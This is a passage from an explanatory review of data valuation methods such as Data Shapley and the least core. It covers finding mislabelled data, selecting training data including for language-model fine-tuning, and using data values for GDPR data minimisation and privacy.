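### Systematic errors and wrong validation labels

Randomly flipped labels are probably the easiest label errors to find, because they conflict with the correct labels of similar examples. But real mistakes often follow a pattern. If annotators regularly label wolves as huskies, the wrong labels are consistent with each other, and a model trained on them learns the same mistake.

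*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a review of 40,000 scanned pages that found wrong or doubtful labels on 4,719 of them, or 11.8 per cent. Confident learning estimated that only 2 to 6 per cent were wrong, depending on the model, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Flagging every page on which the model disagreed with the label found 23.5 to 38.4 per cent of the bad labels, but roughly half or more of the flagged pages were false alarms. Shapley values might do better or worse on such errors, and their success at finding randomly flipped labels is only weak evidence of how they would do.

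The same annotators often label the validation data too. Random mistakes there do limited damage. With two classes, if a random share q of the validation labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy a has an expected measured accuracy of

(1 − q) × a + q × (1 − a) = (1 − 2q) × a + q

The added q doesn't affect the ranking, but the differences between Shapley values are multiplied by 1 − 2q. With 10 per cent of the validation labels wrong, these differences shrink by a fifth on average. This makes bad points harder to distinguish from estimation noise but doesn't systematically change their order.

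Mistakes shared by the training and validation data are much worse. In the nearest-neighbour example with labels right, wrong and right, the values were 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. If the validation example has the same wrong label as the second training point, the recursion gives −1/2, 1/2 and 0. The mislabelled point is now the most valuable, and an engineer who checks the lowest-valued points first would start with a correctly labelled one.

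*CAVA* (2026) found an extreme failure with complementary labels, which name a class that an image does not belong to. The label "cat" means "not a cat", so it is wrong only if the image shows a cat. Nearest-neighbour Shapley values are higher for labels that match nearby validation images, so they ranked these errors as the most valuable data. Their detection score was between 0 and 0.005 in all eight settings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Data-OOB's scores ranged from 0 to 1. This is partly a misuse of the method, because the ordinary utility function doesn't suit such labels, but a user could not have spotted the problem from the values alone.

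appliedAI, a German AI institute, points out that any method that scores models on a fixed validation set depends on that set being clean. Data-OOB avoids this requirement by using the training data for both purposes, but that doesn't help when the training labels share a systematic error. Having independent experts label a small validation set addresses the problem more directly.

### Where to stop inspecting

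In many tests, researchers inspect as many points as there are flipped labels. Semmler and de Benito Delgado note that this number is unknown in practice, so the reported scores depend on information an engineer wouldn't have.

Zero isn't a natural cut-off between good and bad points, because the sign of a value can depend on the baseline and correct points can have negative values. There may also be no visible gap between the two groups. When Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado increased the noise in their inputs, the distribution of values hardly changed. The noisy points moved down the ranking, but their values didn't become more extreme. Semmler and de Benito Delgado suggest looking for places where the curve of sorted values bends, but they didn't test this as a stopping rule.

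Another option is to remove points in batches, retrain each time and stop when accuracy peaks. appliedAI warns that this overfits to the data used for checking, so estimating the final accuracy would require fresh examples. Confident learning estimates the number of errors, but stopping at that estimate would have ended the inspection of the scanned pages far too early.

If people are going to check the labels, a random sample gives a better estimate of the number of errors. Suppose an expert checks 200 randomly chosen points and finds 24 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 12 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points, or about 750 to 1,650 errors in a dataset of 10,000 points. The expert can then check points in batches of 100, starting with the lowest values, and stop when a batch contains too few errors to justify the time. If that happens after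 only 300 errors have been found, the random sample shows that the ranking has missed most of them.

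## Selecting which data to keep or acquire

A smaller training set costs less to label, store and train on, and an organisation may have legal reasons to hold less personal data. Data selection aims to find the k training points, out of n, that together have the highest utility. The usual method is to keep the k points with the highest data values, which assumes that a set with a higher total value will train a better model.

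Adding up values ignores overlap between the points. In the three-point example, the Shapley values rank C first but don't show that B adds only 2 once A is present. The ranking still leads to the best pair here, since C with either A or B achieves 40.

It fails in a slightly different game. Suppose P and Q are identical points that add 30 percentage points in total, whether the training set contains one or both, and a third point, R, always adds 10. The Shapley values are 15 for P, 15 for Q and 10 for R. Keeping the two highest-valued points, P and Q, gives a utility of 30, while keeping P and R would give 40. The least core leads to the same choice, because its only division is also (15, 15, 10). The leave-one-out values of 0, 0 and 10 happen to lead to the right choice, but if R also had a copy, every point's leave-one-out value would be zero.

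Greedy selection avoids this problem by repeatedly choosing the point that adds most to those already chosen. It would choose P or Q first and then R. Choosing 100 of 1,000 points this way takes about 95,000 trainings, as many as 95 full orders in permutation sampling, though the training sets are much smaller. But each step picks the largest of many noisy gains, so the method favours points whose gains on the validation data were high by chance.

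### Removing and acquiring patient records

Ghorbani and Zou tested data selection on patients from the UK Biobank. For breast cancer and for skin cancer, they trained a logistic regression on 285 features of 1,000 patients, half of whom later received the diagnosis. Accuracy on 1,000 other patients was 68.7 per cent for breast cancer and 56.4 per cent for skin cancer. The model got worse when they removed training patients starting with the highest Shapley values, and it improved when they started with the lowest.

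The first of these tests is weaker evidence than it looks. In the game with P, Q and R, removing the two highest-valued points, P and Q, lowers utility from 40 to 10, the largest drop from removing any two points. The Shapley ranking therefore gets a perfect score on this test, even though P and Q are the wrong pair to keep. Removing low-valued points is closer to the task of selecting data, but it mainly shows that the values can identify harmful data.

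Ghorbani and Zou tested data acquisition with a pool of 2,000 candidate patients. They trained a random forest to predict a patient's Shapley value from the features and the diagnosis, then added candidates in order of predicted value. The model improved faster than when they added patients at random or by leave-one-out value, and adding patients with low predicted values could make it worse.

This procedure suits a buyer of existing records better than a clinic recruiting new patients, because the clinic wouldn't know who will develop cancer. The random forest's predictions also don't change as the training set grows, so if one kind of patient was scarce among the original 1,000, it will keep recommending that kind even after enough of them have been added.

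*Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) reports a larger saving for a buyer who works with noisy data over many rounds. To reach the target accuracy of 69.6 per cent within 100 rounds, the buyer needed nearly all the data when selecting at random, but as little as 10 per cent when selecting by Shapley value. However, the buyer first had to acquire every data point for a number of rounds to estimate the values, about 25 rounds when it went on to keep 60 per cent of the data. The 10 per cent figure therefore leaves out most of what the data owners had to disclose.

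Of the 22 British health centres, Nottingham is an obvious candidate for removal because its Shapley value for colon cancer is negative. With so few centres, though, there is no need to rely on the sign of that value. One more training run would show how well the model performs without Nottingham, and a full greedy search over the centres takes at most 253 runs.

### Reweighting for a new target

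Sometimes the training data come from a different population than the one the model will serve. Ghorbani and Zou computed values using a validation set from the target population, deleted the training points with negative values, and retrained with each remaining point weighted by its value. They measured accuracy on separate target data:

| Training data | Target data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
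|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion images from a web search | Images taken by specialists | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| Face photographs, 21% of women | Photographs balanced by sex and skin colour | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| Veterinary notes from a university | Notes from a private practice | 87.5% | 90.1% |

The lesion model was trained on 1,155 images, 165 for each of seven kinds of lesion. Ghorbani and Zou found the images by searching for each lesion's name, and expected many of them to be mislabeled or irrelevant. The final model was still poor, given that guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. They also report improvements when moving from one set of handwritten digits to another and from email spam to text-message spam.

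With 400 test images each, the gains for lesions and faces are too large to be mostly luck, but it is unclear how much of the gain requires Shapley values. The most valuable 20 per cent of the face photographs all showed women, so giving the two sexes equal weight might have achieved much of the same improvement without any valuation. The method also needs labelled examples from the target population, which an engineer could instead add to the training set.

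### Shapley values against the least core

Yan and Procaccia compared the Shapley value and the least core by removing data in blocks of 5 per cent. They used their 200 synthetic points and 600 photographs of dogs and fish, and for each method they trained logistic regressions on at most 50,000 subsets of the data. The least core did significantly better than the other methods on the synthetic data and slightly better than the stronger Shapley algorithm on the photographs. Yan and Procaccia add that removal tests should favour the Shapley value, because it measures individual points, while the least core is designed to keep groups of points from being undervalued.

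This compares estimates made under a tight budget, since 10,000 training runs cover only about 17 full orderings of 600 photographs. A larger budget could change the result.

Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado replicated these tests. On the synthetic data, leave-one-out did about as well as the game-theoretic methods, which made them doubt that the dataset was a good test. No method was clearly best when they removed the worst points, though group testing was useless with so few subsets. On the photographs, the methods differed in accuracy by only 0.2 per cent when they removed the worst points first and 0.5 per cent when they removed the best first, or about one and three of the 600 test photographs.

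They still concluded that the least core is better at identifying high-value points, and said they would choose a Shapley method to find outliers. But with a budget of 5,000 subsets, truncated Shapley sampling beat the least core on the photographs. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Yan and Procaccia's argument for the least core in low-resource settings.

Gemp and colleagues gave each method 50,000 utility evaluations and removed the most valuable points first. The least core identified more important points on two small datasets, of Boston house prices and diabetes patients. The Shapley value did better on Chatbot Arena, in which people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The players in that test were 1,000 votes, and the utility measured how well ratings learned from a subset of them predicted 10,000 other votes.

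These results don't favour either method in general. They also come mostly from removing the points a method values most. A method does well on that test if it finds all the copies of something important, but someone choosing a small training set needs only one of them.

### Why Data Shapley can be no better than random

Data Shapley has a large advantage over random selection in some published comparisons and none in others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain this difference in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* by examining what can be inferred about a set's utility from the Shapley values.

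They treat selection as a hypothesis test. Someone who knows every point's exact Shapley value, and nothing else, must decide which of two sets, S₁ and S₂, has the higher utility. Two numbers describe how reliable the decision rule is:

- TrueNeg is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all utility functions with v(S₁) ≥ v(S₂).
- TruePos is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all utility functions with v(S₁) < v(S₂).

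Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, so the two add up to 1. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule based on Shapley values can do better:

TrueNeg + TruePos ≤ 1

Many games share the same Shapley values, because a game has 2^n − 1 utilities but only n Shapley values. For example, let T be any group of at least two points, and let a set have utility 1 if it contains exactly one member of T, and 0 otherwise. Every Shapley value in this game is zero. By linearity, adding a nonzero multiple of this game to another leaves the other game's Shapley values unchanged but changes the utilities of only some sets. For any two different sets, neither empty nor the full dataset, some choice of T and multiple reverses the order of their utilities.

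This construction can produce impossible utilities. In the three-point example, if T is {A, C} and we add 30 times its game, the Shapley values stay the same, but {A, B} now has a higher utility than {A, C}, 42 to 40. However, {B, C} now has a utility of 70, which would mean an accuracy of 120 per cent. The theorem is about the worst case over all functions, including ones that no learning algorithm could produce.

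Wang and colleagues also give a realistic example in which a validation set draws equally on three sources and three owners hold training data. In the first case, each owner has data from a different source. In the second, owners 1 and 2 each have data from the first two sources, and owner 3 has data from the third.

| Owners in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
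| Utility, different sources | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Utility, owners 1 and 2 overlap | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. A buyer who can afford data from two owners should avoid the pair 1 and 2 in the second case, but because the values are equal, choosing by value is the same as choosing at random. The least core also gives each owner 1/3 in both cases. Its deficit e* rises from 0 to 1/3, which shows that something has changed but not which owners overlap.

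The same theorem covers leave-one-out and Banzhaf values. It assumes that the analyst has only the values. But an analyst who estimated them by permutation sampling also has scores for models trained on thousands of subsets, and could use those scores to detect overlap or keep the best subset found.

### When ranking does work

Ranking by Shapley value is optimal if the points have a single order of quality that holds in every context. Wang and colleagues describe a class of utility functions with this property, which they call monotonically transformed modular functions:

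v(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over S)

Each point has a fixed weight wᵢ, and f never decreases, so replacing a point with one of higher weight never lowers the utility, whatever else the set contains. The k points with the highest weights therefore form the best set of size k, and the Shapley values rank the points in the same order as their weights.

The three-point example belongs to this class, which explains why the ranking worked there. With w₀ = 0, a weight of 2 for A and B and 3 for C gives the possible sets total weights of 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The corresponding utilities are 0, 10, 10, 12, 40 and 42, which never decrease as the weight rises. The game with P, Q and R doesn't belong to the class. P alone has a higher utility than R alone, so P would need the higher weight, but adding R to Q gives a higher utility than adding P to Q.

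Wang and colleagues show that some common classifiers produce such functions. A kernel classifier, for instance, predicts by a weighted vote of the training points' labels, with more weight on points similar to the new input, and whether the prediction is right depends only on the sum of these votes. This argument applies to one validation example at a time, because a training point's weight differs between examples. Accuracy over a whole validation set therefore generally falls outside the class.

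A second result applies to datasets that mix clean and bad points. If replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the utility of any set, the clean points have the highest Shapley values, and if there are k of them, they are the best set of size k. This helps explain why Shapley values find flipped labels fairly well. The result doesn't help with choosing among the clean points, such as when only half of them can be kept.

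### Tests on clean and noisy data

Wang and colleagues' experiments used training sets of 200 points and validation sets of 2,000. They estimated the Shapley values by training on 40,000 subsets, equivalent to 200 full orderings of the training points. For each subset size, they also drew 50,000 random subsets and recorded the average and highest utility.

On clean data, the sets chosen by Data Shapley were at best slightly better than the average random set, and sometimes worse. As Wang and colleagues flipped more labels, their advantage over the average random set grew. With many flipped labels, the chosen sets matched or beat the best of the 50,000 random sets. The pattern was similar for logistic regression and a small neural network.

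The best random set is an informative comparison because finding it costs about as much as estimating the Shapley values. An engineer with clean data, a fixed target size and enough computing power for 50,000 trainings would have done much better to try random subsets and keep the best one. (Some of that advantage comes from overfitting, since the experiment scored every set on the same validation data that guided the choice. The Shapley selections benefited from this too.)

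Wang and colleagues also propose a way to predict whether the ranking will work on a particular dataset. They fit a function of the form above to 32,000 of the subsets already needed for the Shapley estimate and check it on another 8,000. Their predictor is the share of the variation in utility that the function leaves unexplained. They tested it on 200 versions of each dataset, with 0 to 50 per cent of the labels flipped, selecting 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the points. The selections were good when the unexplained share was small, but their quality varied widely when it was large.

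This check is sensible and takes little compute. It works for comparing noisier and cleaner versions of data from one domain, but Wang and colleagues are less sure about comparisons between domains.

They try to explain the pattern with a bound. Take a random set S and make a second set S′ by switching each point in or out with probability (1 − ρ)/2. If c is the correlation between v(S) and v(S′), the unexplained share for the best-fitting function is at most

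(1 − c) / (1 − ρ²)

But c can't exceed ρ, so this bound is always above one half and can't guarantee a good fit. The experiments are better evidence, because c and the quality of the fit were strongly correlated in them.

### Duplicates and diminishing returns

*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) proves that diminishing returns don't make it safe to select data by ranking their values, even if the analyst knows every value exactly and extra data never hurt.

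The proof uses groups of duplicates and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose there are eleven groups of ten identical points, and a set gains a group's full worth by containing at least one of its members. One group is worth 9.1 percentage points and each of the others 9. Every point's Shapley value is a tenth of its group's worth, so the ten members of the first group rank just ahead of all the other points. Choosing the top ten therefore gives only 9.1 percentage points, much less than the average of about 62 from ten points chosen at random. One point from each of ten groups, including the first, would give 90.1.

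Choosing points at random with probabilities proportional to their values doesn't solve the problem in general. In another constructed example, a few groups are very valuable, but the many unimportant groups have a larger total value and take up most of the draws. This remains true even if the analyst recalculates the values after every choice. Greedy selection always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible utility when returns diminish and adding data never lowers utility.

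The paper then gives a condition under which ranking does have a guarantee. The curvature κ of a game compares what each point adds when it arrives last with what it adds alone:

κ = 1 − the smallest value of [v(N) − v(N without i)] / v({i}) over all points i

If κ = 0, nothing overlaps and the utilities simply add up. If any useful point has an exact duplicate, κ = 1. With diminishing returns, the top k points achieve at least these shares of the best possible utility:

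- **Leave-one-out:** 1 − e^(−(1−κ))
- **Shapley:** 1 − e^(−(1−κ)²)

At κ = 0.5, the guarantees are 39 per cent for leave-one-out and 22 per cent for Shapley. At κ = 0.9, they are 10 per cent and 1 per cent. These are lower limits, and actual results can be far better. For example, ranking is optimal at κ = 0, but the formulas guarantee only 63 per cent. Because κ depends on the single most redundant point, it is probably close to 1 for most large training sets, where removing one point changes almost nothing. The condition is therefore more useful for explaining what goes wrong than for guaranteeing results in practice.

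### Spikes and coverage

Learning often violates diminishing returns, especially when the training set is small. The paper's example is a classifier that must learn a threshold at 1/2 on a line from 0 to 1. If all its training points are on one side of the threshold, it predicts the same label everywhere and is right half the time. Once it has points on both sides, it puts the threshold midway between the closest two points on opposite sides.

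Suppose the only training point is at 0. Adding a point just above 1/2 moves the threshold to about 1/4 and raises accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent. If the set also contained a point just below 1/2, the same addition would gain almost twice as much, raising accuracy from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. The paper calls such jumps supermodular spikes.

Greedy selection can also fail when utility spikes. If a group of points becomes useful only after the set contains several of them, the first few appear worthless, so greedy selection may not add them. When the number of points needed differs between groups and nobody knows it in advance, no selection method can guarantee a fixed share of the best utility.

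Spikes become smaller once the data cover the important regions. For the threshold classifier with m random training points, the expected size of the largest violation of diminishing returns is at most 4/m. In the paper's experiments, violations also shrank as the pool of training points grew, both for a logistic regression and for a small neural network that distinguishes handwritten threes from fives. However, the gains still available also shrink as the training set grows, so a violation of a tenth of a percentage point is no longer small if most points add less than that.

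The practical advice is to remove duplicates, make sure the data cover every important region, and only then rank the points. Removing duplicates could mean grouping very similar points and valuing each group as one player. This advice seems sound and takes little effort to follow, although the paper's experiments measure violations of diminishing returns and don't test the full procedure. They also don't show how much the final ranking adds. After the first two steps, a random choice from the remaining data may already be quite good.

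Valuing whole sources instead of individual points accounts for duplicates within a source but not for overlap between sources. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* gives a formula for large numbers of owners. Under this formula, two owners with the same unusual and useful data would both get high values, so a buyer who selected by value would pay for both.

### Choosing data for language models

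Most recent work on selection for language models concerns fine-tuning, especially instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. Fine-tuning a large model on thousands of subsets takes too much computation, so researchers look for substitutes. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several. One calculates Shapley values with a simpler model and transfers them to the language model. Another, LimaCost, values an example by how much reference data it takes to approximate the example's gradient, without using subsets. In-Run Data Shapley also avoids retraining, but it too gives each example a single number.

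Even with such shortcuts, Shapley-style methods can require a lot of computation. *HARP* (2026) notes that one such method for refining instruction data comes closer to the real objective, performance after fine-tuning, but adds substantial computational overhead. Much simpler competing methods filter examples with rules, or score their quality or difficulty with a small model, before any training.

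Transferring values from a small model to a larger one assumes that both would rank the data similarly. Xu, Luo and colleagues (*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, 2026) use a logistic regression as a stand-in for a language model and estimate each source's Shapley value from 64 random orders. Their ranking by leave-one-out gain agrees strongly with the measured utility and beats ranking by the number of rows or tokens. But the same logistic regression defines that utility, so the agreement shows only that the procedure is internally consistent, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also multiply every gain by a factor for the size of the target model, but this can't correct a wrong ranking because the factor is the same for all sources.

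*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. It compares a selection method called NASH with taking the highest-valued examples, and reports that NASH substantially outperforms Data Shapley and the other baselines. The tests include fine-tuning BERT and Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on film reviews, paraphrases and textual inference. According to the paper, this matches the largest scale in related work on making Data Shapley more efficient. The results support changing how Shapley-type methods select data, but they don't support simply taking the highest-valued examples. The tasks are also narrow classification problems, so the results are a limited guide to training a general assistant.

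*Add-One-In* (2025) is inspired by the Shapley value but does not compute it. It builds a set one example at a time, and at each step a language model is prompted to choose the candidate that would add the most quality and diversity. This is closer to greedy selection than to Data Shapley because each choice depends on the examples already in the set, and it uses no utility function. On Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, a model trained on the selected examples, less than 10 per cent of the data, performed better than one trained on the full set.

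That result doesn't by itself show that the selection was good. *Add-One-In* also cites earlier findings that a small representative subset often matches the full dataset, so a random tenth of Alpaca might do well too. The fairest test of any of these methods compares it with a random sample of the same size, drawn after removing duplicates and obviously bad examples, and counts the compute used for valuation as part of the training budget.

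## Using data values for data minimisation

The principle of data minimisation, set out in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which an organisation processes them. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) found similar requirements in laws elsewhere, including those of California and Brazil.

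Data values seem to offer a way to apply data minimisation. If a person's record adds little to a model's accuracy, or lowers it, the record is apparently unnecessary, and the organisation could delete it and stop collecting others like it. Removal experiments suggest that low-valued points can often be deleted without harming performance, but they don't measure whether anyone's privacy improves.

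### The signal-map study

Alimpertis, Markopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Prediction Framework for Signal Maps*, tried using data values for data minimisation on measurements of mobile-phone signal strength. Each measurement includes a location and a time, so it shows where the phone's owner was. The model predicts which places have bad coverage, meaning one bar or less. The researchers scored it by recall, the share of bad-coverage measurements it identifies.

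For one phone cell on a university campus, they estimated the Shapley values of 5,777 training measurements with TMC-Shapley, using a looser stopping rule than Ghorbani and Zou's. They then deleted the measurements in batches of 5 per cent, starting with the lowest values. After each batch they retrained the model and tested it on 1,925 held-out measurements that were not used in the valuation.

| Share deleted | Measurements left | Recall | Held-out measurements flagged as bad coverage |
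|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,777 | 0.64 | 541 |
| 25% | 4,337 | 0.82 | 885 |
| 50% | 2,897 | 0.91 | 1,183 |
| 65% | 2,032 | 0.99 | 1,631 |
| 70% | 1,745 | 0.33 | 195 |

In the main result, recall rose from 0.64 to 0.99 when 65 per cent of the data was removed. The abstract gives 70 per cent, but recall in this cell had collapsed by then. Alimpertis and colleagues chose the cut-off where recall peaked on the held-out data, and they had no further data on which to check it. Removing one more batch would have ruined the model.

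A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that the model was moving towards predicting bad coverage everywhere, which would guarantee perfect recall. About a third of the training measurements had bad coverage. If the held-out data were similar, roughly 1,000 of the 1,631 warnings at the peak were false, and overall accuracy had fallen from about 80 per cent to below 50. An operator who cares only about missed bad spots might accept this, but it is weak evidence that the deleted data were unnecessary. Deleting measurements at random neither improved recall nor reduced it quickly, so it may have been possible to discard much of the data without valuing it first.

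The privacy gain is also doubtful. The measurements came from two users, who had 5,521 and 256 of them at the start and still had 1,948 and 85 at the peak. Nearly two thousand locations are plenty to work out where someone lives. The measurements deleted between the peak and the collapse came mainly from two heavily sampled areas, around home and work. When Alimpertis and colleagues switched to a score that counts errors equally across the map, measurements from such areas received very low values. The choice of utility function can therefore affect whether this procedure keeps or deletes the most revealing data.

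### A formal definition of minimisation

Ganesh and colleagues turn the legal principle into an optimisation problem. They treat the dataset as a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, from which an organisation can delete any single entry. The problem is to minimise the number of entries kept, subject to

J(model trained on the kept entries) − J(model trained on all entries) ≤ α

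Here J is the average loss on the complete original table, and α is the largest drop in performance the organisation will accept. Deciding entry by entry matters because different data can be relevant for different people. For example, a lender might need one applicant's medical history but not another's.

Solving the problem exactly is intractable, so they tested approximate methods. On a bank's marketing data, the best method kept only 18.75 per cent of the entries with a 2 per cent loss in accuracy, and 6.25 per cent with a 5 per cent loss. The amount of "necessary" data thus differs threefold between two fairly small values of α, and Article 5 doesn't specify which to use. Simple baselines, including deleting random rows, also removed a lot of data.

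Deleting whole records is a special case. In the terms of cooperative game theory, the organisation looks for the smallest coalition S with

v(S) ≥ v(N) − α

In the three-point example, suppose α is 2 percentage points. A and C are then enough, and so are B and C. Either of the near-duplicates, A or B, can therefore be removed, but not both. Their leave-one-out, Shapley and least-core values are equal, so these values don't determine which one to remove. Once A is removed, B's leave-one-out value rises from 2 to 30.

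Whether a record is necessary depends on which other records remain, so an organisation can't establish necessity by checking each record's value against a threshold. It would have to delete records in small batches and recalculate the values each time, which multiplies the computation. Alimpertis and colleagues retrained the model after every batch but ranked the measurements only once.

### Valuation comes after collection

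An organisation can calculate a record's value only once it has the record, which is a serious limitation because data minimisation also covers collection. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), survey minimisation techniques by who applies them, when, and against which threats. They distinguish horizontal minimisation, which reduces the number of records, from vertical minimisation, which reduces the information in each record. Value-based deletion is horizontal and falls under what they call data selection.

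Their assessment of data selection is discouraging. Current methods require all the examples in advance, so they offer no protection if the collector is untrustworthy or an attacker intercepts the data during collection. Deletion protects stored data only if the collector also replaces the original database. The people whose records remain get no benefit and may be worse off, because a model trained for the same number of steps on fewer records processes each one more often and is more likely to memorise it. Staab and colleagues even treat later, corrective minimisation as a failed attempt, since the data may already have been exposed.

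I think that criticism is a little harsh, because deleting a record that nobody needs still removes it from any future breach. In the running example, a hospital sends patient records to a cloud company for training, and any records it drops beforehand never reach the cloud. But the hospital uses the cloud because it can't afford to train the model itself, so it could hardly afford the thousands of training runs that a Shapley estimate typically requires. It would need a method that needs less computation, such as nearest-neighbour values.

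Few studies appear to have directly tested Shapley or core values for data minimisation. Staab and colleagues list eight studies that explicitly address data minimisation in machine learning, and describe none of them as using either kind of value. Their list omits the signal-map study, though, so it may have missed others.

Values from an existing dataset could still guide future collection. This is relatively practical for signal maps because a phone can detect its location before uploading anything and could skip places the map already covers well. A clinic, by contrast, can't know a new patient's diagnosis in advance.

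In *Learning To Limit Data Collection Via Scaling Laws*, Shabanian, Shanmugam and colleagues model how performance improves as data accumulate, rather than valuing individual records. They base their criterion for limiting collection on the slope of this performance curve. Once the curve flattens, the organisation has little reason to ask more people for their data. This addresses the timing problem much more directly than data values do, but it is less informative about which records to keep. Their results also suggest that minimisation may conflict with fairness.

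### Low value does not mean low risk

Data values don't measure the harm that disclosing a record would cause. A hospital might use them to decide which patient records to delete. If the validation data include patients with a rare disease, a training record from another patient with that disease may be one of the few that help the model recognise it. The hospital would then keep this record for its high value, although it may also be the easiest to trace to a named person, and delete hundreds of redundant records of common complaints. The remaining dataset would be smaller, but its average record would be more sensitive.

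Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, likewise suggest that high-value data are likely to be sensitive, but they don't measure this. If so, paying people according to their data values would put the most pressure to share data on the people whose data are most sensitive.

If the validation data contain nobody with a rare disease, a record from a patient who has it may look worthless. Deleting the record protects that patient's privacy but leaves the model worse at diagnosing others with the disease. The same problem can affect large groups, as it did women in the German credit data that Naggita and LaChance studied.

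Deleting data can also protect people less than it seems to. Ganesh and colleagues consider one attacker who obtains the minimised table and fills in the gaps from correlated attributes, and another who matches its rows to an outside dataset. They conclude that current minimisation requirements do not provide the privacy people expect. In one example, a standard method for filling in missing values restored much of the deleted detail in images of handwritten digits. Deleting a person's entire record protects that person more than deleting a few entries, but it does not protect the people who remain. Ganesh and colleagues also report that taking privacy risk into account during minimisation gives a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. A ranking by data value alone cannot account for that risk.

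Reducing the detail in each record often lowers the risk more directly. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that replaces exact inputs with broader categories, such as an exact age with a ten-year range, as long as the model's accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The method applies to the new data a trained model needs to make predictions, so it complements deleting training records.

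### What a data value reveals

Publishing a data value can itself disclose information, because the value of one record depends on all the others. In the three-point example, A's Shapley value is 9.33 if B is in the dataset and 20 if it isn't. Someone who knows enough about the rest of the data could submit a copy of a neighbour's medical record, ask for its value, and infer from a low value that the neighbour is already in the dataset, which would be a serious disclosure if the dataset covers patients at an HIV clinic.

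Watson and colleagues try to prevent this with differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any one record. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[output on the first is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output on the second is in O]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including or excluding one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

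The amount of noise depends on how much a single record can change the answer. Ordinary permutation sampling uses nearly the whole dataset to value one point, which makes it hard to limit any one record's influence. Watson and colleagues therefore assume that adding a point to a set of size k changes the score by at most c/k, for some constant c. Large sets then matter little, and the algorithm samples sets of size k in proportion to 1/k². Each record has only a small chance of entering the calculation, which reduces the noise needed for a given ε.

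In tests with logistic regression at ε = 1, the rank correlation between the private and non-private values was 0.61 on census data and 0.89 on diabetes data. That is high enough to find many of the most and least useful records, but with a correlation of 0.61, many individual decisions to delete a record would look arbitrary. Some loss is unavoidable, since preserving the ranking exactly would defeat the purpose of making the values private. The theoretical guarantee excludes neural networks. It covers the release of one value, and releasing values for thousands of people weakens it.

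This noise protects against anyone who sees the published values, but not against the party that calculates them, which still needs the records. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, from October 2025, calls this the hidden cost of valuation. People must hand over their data for assessment even if the data turn out to be worth almost nothing. The paper proposes a data union, which holds its members' records and releases only noisy copies to a buyer. Each new copy uses up more of a record's privacy budget, which the union limits. The paper argues that every member should receive a minimum payment, whatever their Shapley value, because everyone bears some of the hidden cost.

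The simulation used Yelp reviews and a nearest-neighbour model, and its privacy protection was weak. Each copy had a budget of ε = 1, but budgets add up over repeated rounds. After the roughly 25 rounds a buyer could need to estimate the values, the permitted factor is about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee gives almost no protection. The buyer also averaged the copies to remove the noise, and in one run with a budget of 50 per record, the averaged data gave slightly better accuracy than the originals. A union could insist on a much smaller budget, but simulated buyers using another selection strategy rarely reached their target with a budget below 20.

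### Does the law require less data?

All of this assumes that minimisation means using less data, which some lawyers and regulators dispute. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) argues that the principle limits processing to what a legitimate purpose requires, whatever the volume. On this reading, a very large dataset can be lawful if the purpose requires it, and even a single item can be excessive if it doesn't. The centre is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies, so it has an interest in a flexible reading. But it reports similar statements from public authorities. For example, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein say that the principle does not require using less data, and that processing large datasets to prevent biased results can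 be legitimate.

The disagreement is over how broadly a company may define its purpose and how much performance it must give up. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership accepts that processing is unnecessary if less personal data would achieve the same result. It also cites a case in which France's regulator refused a pharmaceutical company access to the records of all active patients at certain medical centres, because most of them did not have the disease under study. But the centre says that data which seem unnecessary now may prove essential later, and it wants flexible limits on retention. It reports that Britain's regulator does not consider possible future usefulness a good enough reason to process more data. A data value can't resolve this disagreement, since it measures usefulness for only one model and one performance score.

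A study for the European Parliament, which Goldsteen and colleagues cite, suggests that minimisation may sometimes mean making data harder to connect to individuals rather than reducing the amount of it. On that reading, deleting low-valued records may not achieve minimisation at all.

To apply the centre's proposed test for necessity, an organisation has to find out how a smaller dataset would affect results and whether the returns from more data flatten out. It can do both by training on random subsets of several sizes, which takes a few dozen runs and doesn't require data values. Data values become useful if the organisation then wants to do better than deleting records at random. In that case, it should test a model trained on the reduced dataset on fresh data, separately for the groups most likely to lose out, and assess the privacy risk of the records it plans to keep.

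## Crediting participants in federated learning

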